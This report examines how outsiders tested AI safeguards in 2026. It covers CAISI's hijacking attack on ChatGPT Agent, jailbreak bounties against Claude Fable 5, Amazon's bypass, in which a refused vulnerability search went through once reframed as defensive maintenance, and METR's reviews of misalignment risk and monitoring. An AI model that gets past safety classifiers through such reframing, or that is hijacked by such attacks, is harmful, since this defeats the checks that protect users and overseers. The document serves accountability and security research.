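By the end of this period, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before the attack was ready.

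The American institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day.

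CAISI found the attack by combining expertise in ordinary software security with expertise in attacking AI models. A company could hire people with both, so finding the attack didn't require an outsider. But OpenAI's staff had already tested the product and apparently hadn't found it, and the company says outside experts help it notice problems it might otherwise miss.

It is harder to say how much the UK institute added. Other testers, inside and outside OpenAI, spent more than 5,000 hours on the company's biological safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the institute's findings duplicated theirs. A criminal without the institute's special access would also have had much more trouble finding some of the failures.

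Even so, these two projects weaken the argument that insiders are better testers because they have better access. Outsiders with enough access can learn how a system works without having helped make the decisions that shaped it. Access and skill probably matter more for finding flaws than who employs the tester.

### How Anthropic tested Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, was a much more public test of a developer's safety claims. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5 has extra safety classifiers, and when they detect a request about a risky subject, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

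In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

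Anthropic's launch announcement describes some of the tests:

- An outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.
- The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test.
- An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none.
- An automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and try again when Fable blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier Claude models.

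The UK institute's partial success is the most informative of these results because it suggests that a longer search might have produced a universal jailbreak. The test of 30 known techniques is the least reassuring, since the partner sent only single messages and real attackers can adapt. The automated attacker could adapt, but most of its tasks were simple.

If each hour of searching is equally productive, the rule of three implies that the bounty's 1,000 hours without a find are compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 330 hours or so. The public could easily spend more hours searching than the bounty hunters did. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million of them, and one in 100,000 spent an hour trying to break it, they would add 2,000 hours of searching, twice as much as the bounty. Most of these people would be less skilled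 than bounty hunters, though, and Anthropic could ban some of them.

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it probably couldn't rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make finding one take enough time and resources that the company could catch attackers before they used it widely.

### From a disputed jailbreak to export controls

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable's restrictions and published screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that this was not a true jailbreak, because some of the answers had not come from Fable and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had persuaded the model to keep answering after it refused, but according to Anthropic this left the separate classifiers intact.

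Amazon's researchers then found another way around the safeguards. The table combines Anthropic's account with Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about its findings, and at least five other companies contact officials that evening or the next morning |
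| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, about 5:20 p.m. | The government imposes export controls on both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

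Anthropic had privately shown Amazon's research paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to examine the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary defensive maintenance. They then turned its output into tests by hand, in several steps.

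Moussouris considers this normal work for a defender. But Kahn (2026) points out in Fortune that Fable had to find the vulnerabilities before it could repair them, so an attacker might use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

Anthropic tested whether other models could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all could. In one case, Fable had also written code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could write such code too, including the small and relatively old Claude Haiku 4.5.

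Officials described a far more serious problem. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. A White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

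### What the Fable dispute can establish

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is less informative about what the bypass could have done on harder code, where Fable's greater ability might have mattered. A task easy enough for weaker models can't show how much a stronger model would help with a harder one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it hasn't described a test on harder targets.

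Moussouris's account supports Anthropic. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but Moussouris says in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was not paying for the review. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models had similar abilities. That argument didn't depend on reading Amazon's paper. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, so the letter adds little evidence about the bypass itself.

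The officials' claim about full hacking abilities has much less public support. Neither Axios nor Fox Business describes what the other five companies found, and Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at Amazon's technique, which would be odd if the technique had unlocked everything Mythos could do. But officials may have relied on unpublished evidence or on Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation.

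Officials still had a reasonable concern. They had a report of a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic, which stood to lose money from a suspension, was telling them it was minor. Anthropic may have been right, but officials could not safely assume so on its word alone.

The case is weaker evidence about whether outsiders find flaws that internal testing misses. Amazon reported a bypass within about two days of the launch, after thousands of hours of earlier testing, but much of that testing was external. The headline result also concerned universal jailbreaks, while Amazon's bypass was narrow, and Anthropic had said it expected people to find narrow ones. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it considers the reported behaviour to fall within that margin.

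Amazon was also an unusual outsider. It is a major investor in Anthropic, offers Anthropic's models through a cloud service, and later helped draft the severity scale for jailbreaks. Its researchers were experts who could reach senior officials by phone. Their discovery is therefore weak evidence of what anonymous users or bounty hunters would have found in the same two days. Kahn reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

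0DIN, the company that buys jailbreaks, tried a catalogue of known jailbreaks on successive Claude models and reported that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable test short, so the true number for Fable was probably higher. 0DIN was also promoting its own scanner, and a catalogue of old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. Still, the results are consistent with Anthropic's claims that Fable was harder to jailbreak than earlier models and that some narrow jailbreaks remained.

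### Getting a flaw repaired

Outside pressure led to a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in a few of the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

It is less clear whether the repair made anyone safer. Anthropic gives no figure for how much additional harmless coding work the classifier interrupts. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the code in Amazon's tests, the repair may therefore have inconvenienced programmers without hindering attackers much. The repair would be more useful if the technique also worked on difficult targets that only Fable could handle.

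Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked it, but the extra false alarms are the kind of drawback Moussouris warned about.

Pressure can therefore make a company act without ensuring that it chooses the right priority. The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was, so a minor flaw could lead to the withdrawal of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The think tank R Street argues that the directive amounted to mandatory government approval for new models, which a recent executive order had explicitly ruled out.

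CAISI's findings about ChatGPT Agent were easier for OpenAI to act on. The testers had a working demonstration and were already collaborating with the company, and the attack relied on ordinary software faults that engineers could correct. A private report was enough, without any threat to withdraw the product.

Most researchers have neither CAISI's contacts nor Amazon's influence. Anthropic rejected Pliny's claim in the same week that Amazon's report led to Fable being taken offline, although Anthropic considered both finds minor. It may have been right about Pliny, but there was no independent body to settle the dispute. A researcher in that position can publish the find, which may help attackers, or accept the company's decision.

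Longpre, Klyman and colleagues make three proposals to improve the position of outside researchers:

1. Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules about how they test.
2. Developers should accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules.
3. The industry should build a way to pass reports to every company that a flaw affects, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

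A safe harbour matters because testing safeguards can look like attacking them. Someone who tries to get forbidden information from a chatbot may be breaking its terms of use, and the company could close their account or take legal action. The Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's internal code had gone outside the rules of its bounty, so they could not count on the bounty's protection. OpenAI paid them, but more cautious researchers might not have tried.

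Developers have since adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some flaws beyond ordinary software security. When the government lifted the controls on Fable, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. This covers some of the third proposal, but reporting to a government does not ensure that every affected developer is told.

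Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention legal protection for researchers. The new programme also covers only one model and one kind of harm, so anyone who finds that Fable gives dangerous medical advice would have to report it some other way.

Internal testing is a poor substitute for outside pressure. Once a company decides to repair a flaw, its staff can do so faster than anyone else, but they can't force that decision. Outsiders sometimes can, and a trusted reporting channel with agreed severity levels would make them more likely to push for the repairs that matter.

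### Believing a developer's own assessment

Outside review can be useful even when it finds no new flaw, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In these reports, Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

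In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

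The difference in reasoning matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models' abilities are limited, the finding will stop being reassuring as those abilities grow. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public report alone could not have known.

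Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the report, so they could test its arguments but not check the facts behind them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR soon got much closer access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team could, and that Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, as Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese online newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

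METR then used extensive internal data to revisit automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company cited its expectations of future models rather than the performance of current ones, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

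Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and describe which findings depended on that material. Anthropic's concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

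Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to trust an evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence. A financial auditor can apply accepted rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore largely a matter of judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to challenge it or develop better standards.

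In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects to METR's closeness to AI companies as well as its methods. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has still published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, but readers can't tell whether a reviewer with weaker ties would have been harsher.

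SE Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.
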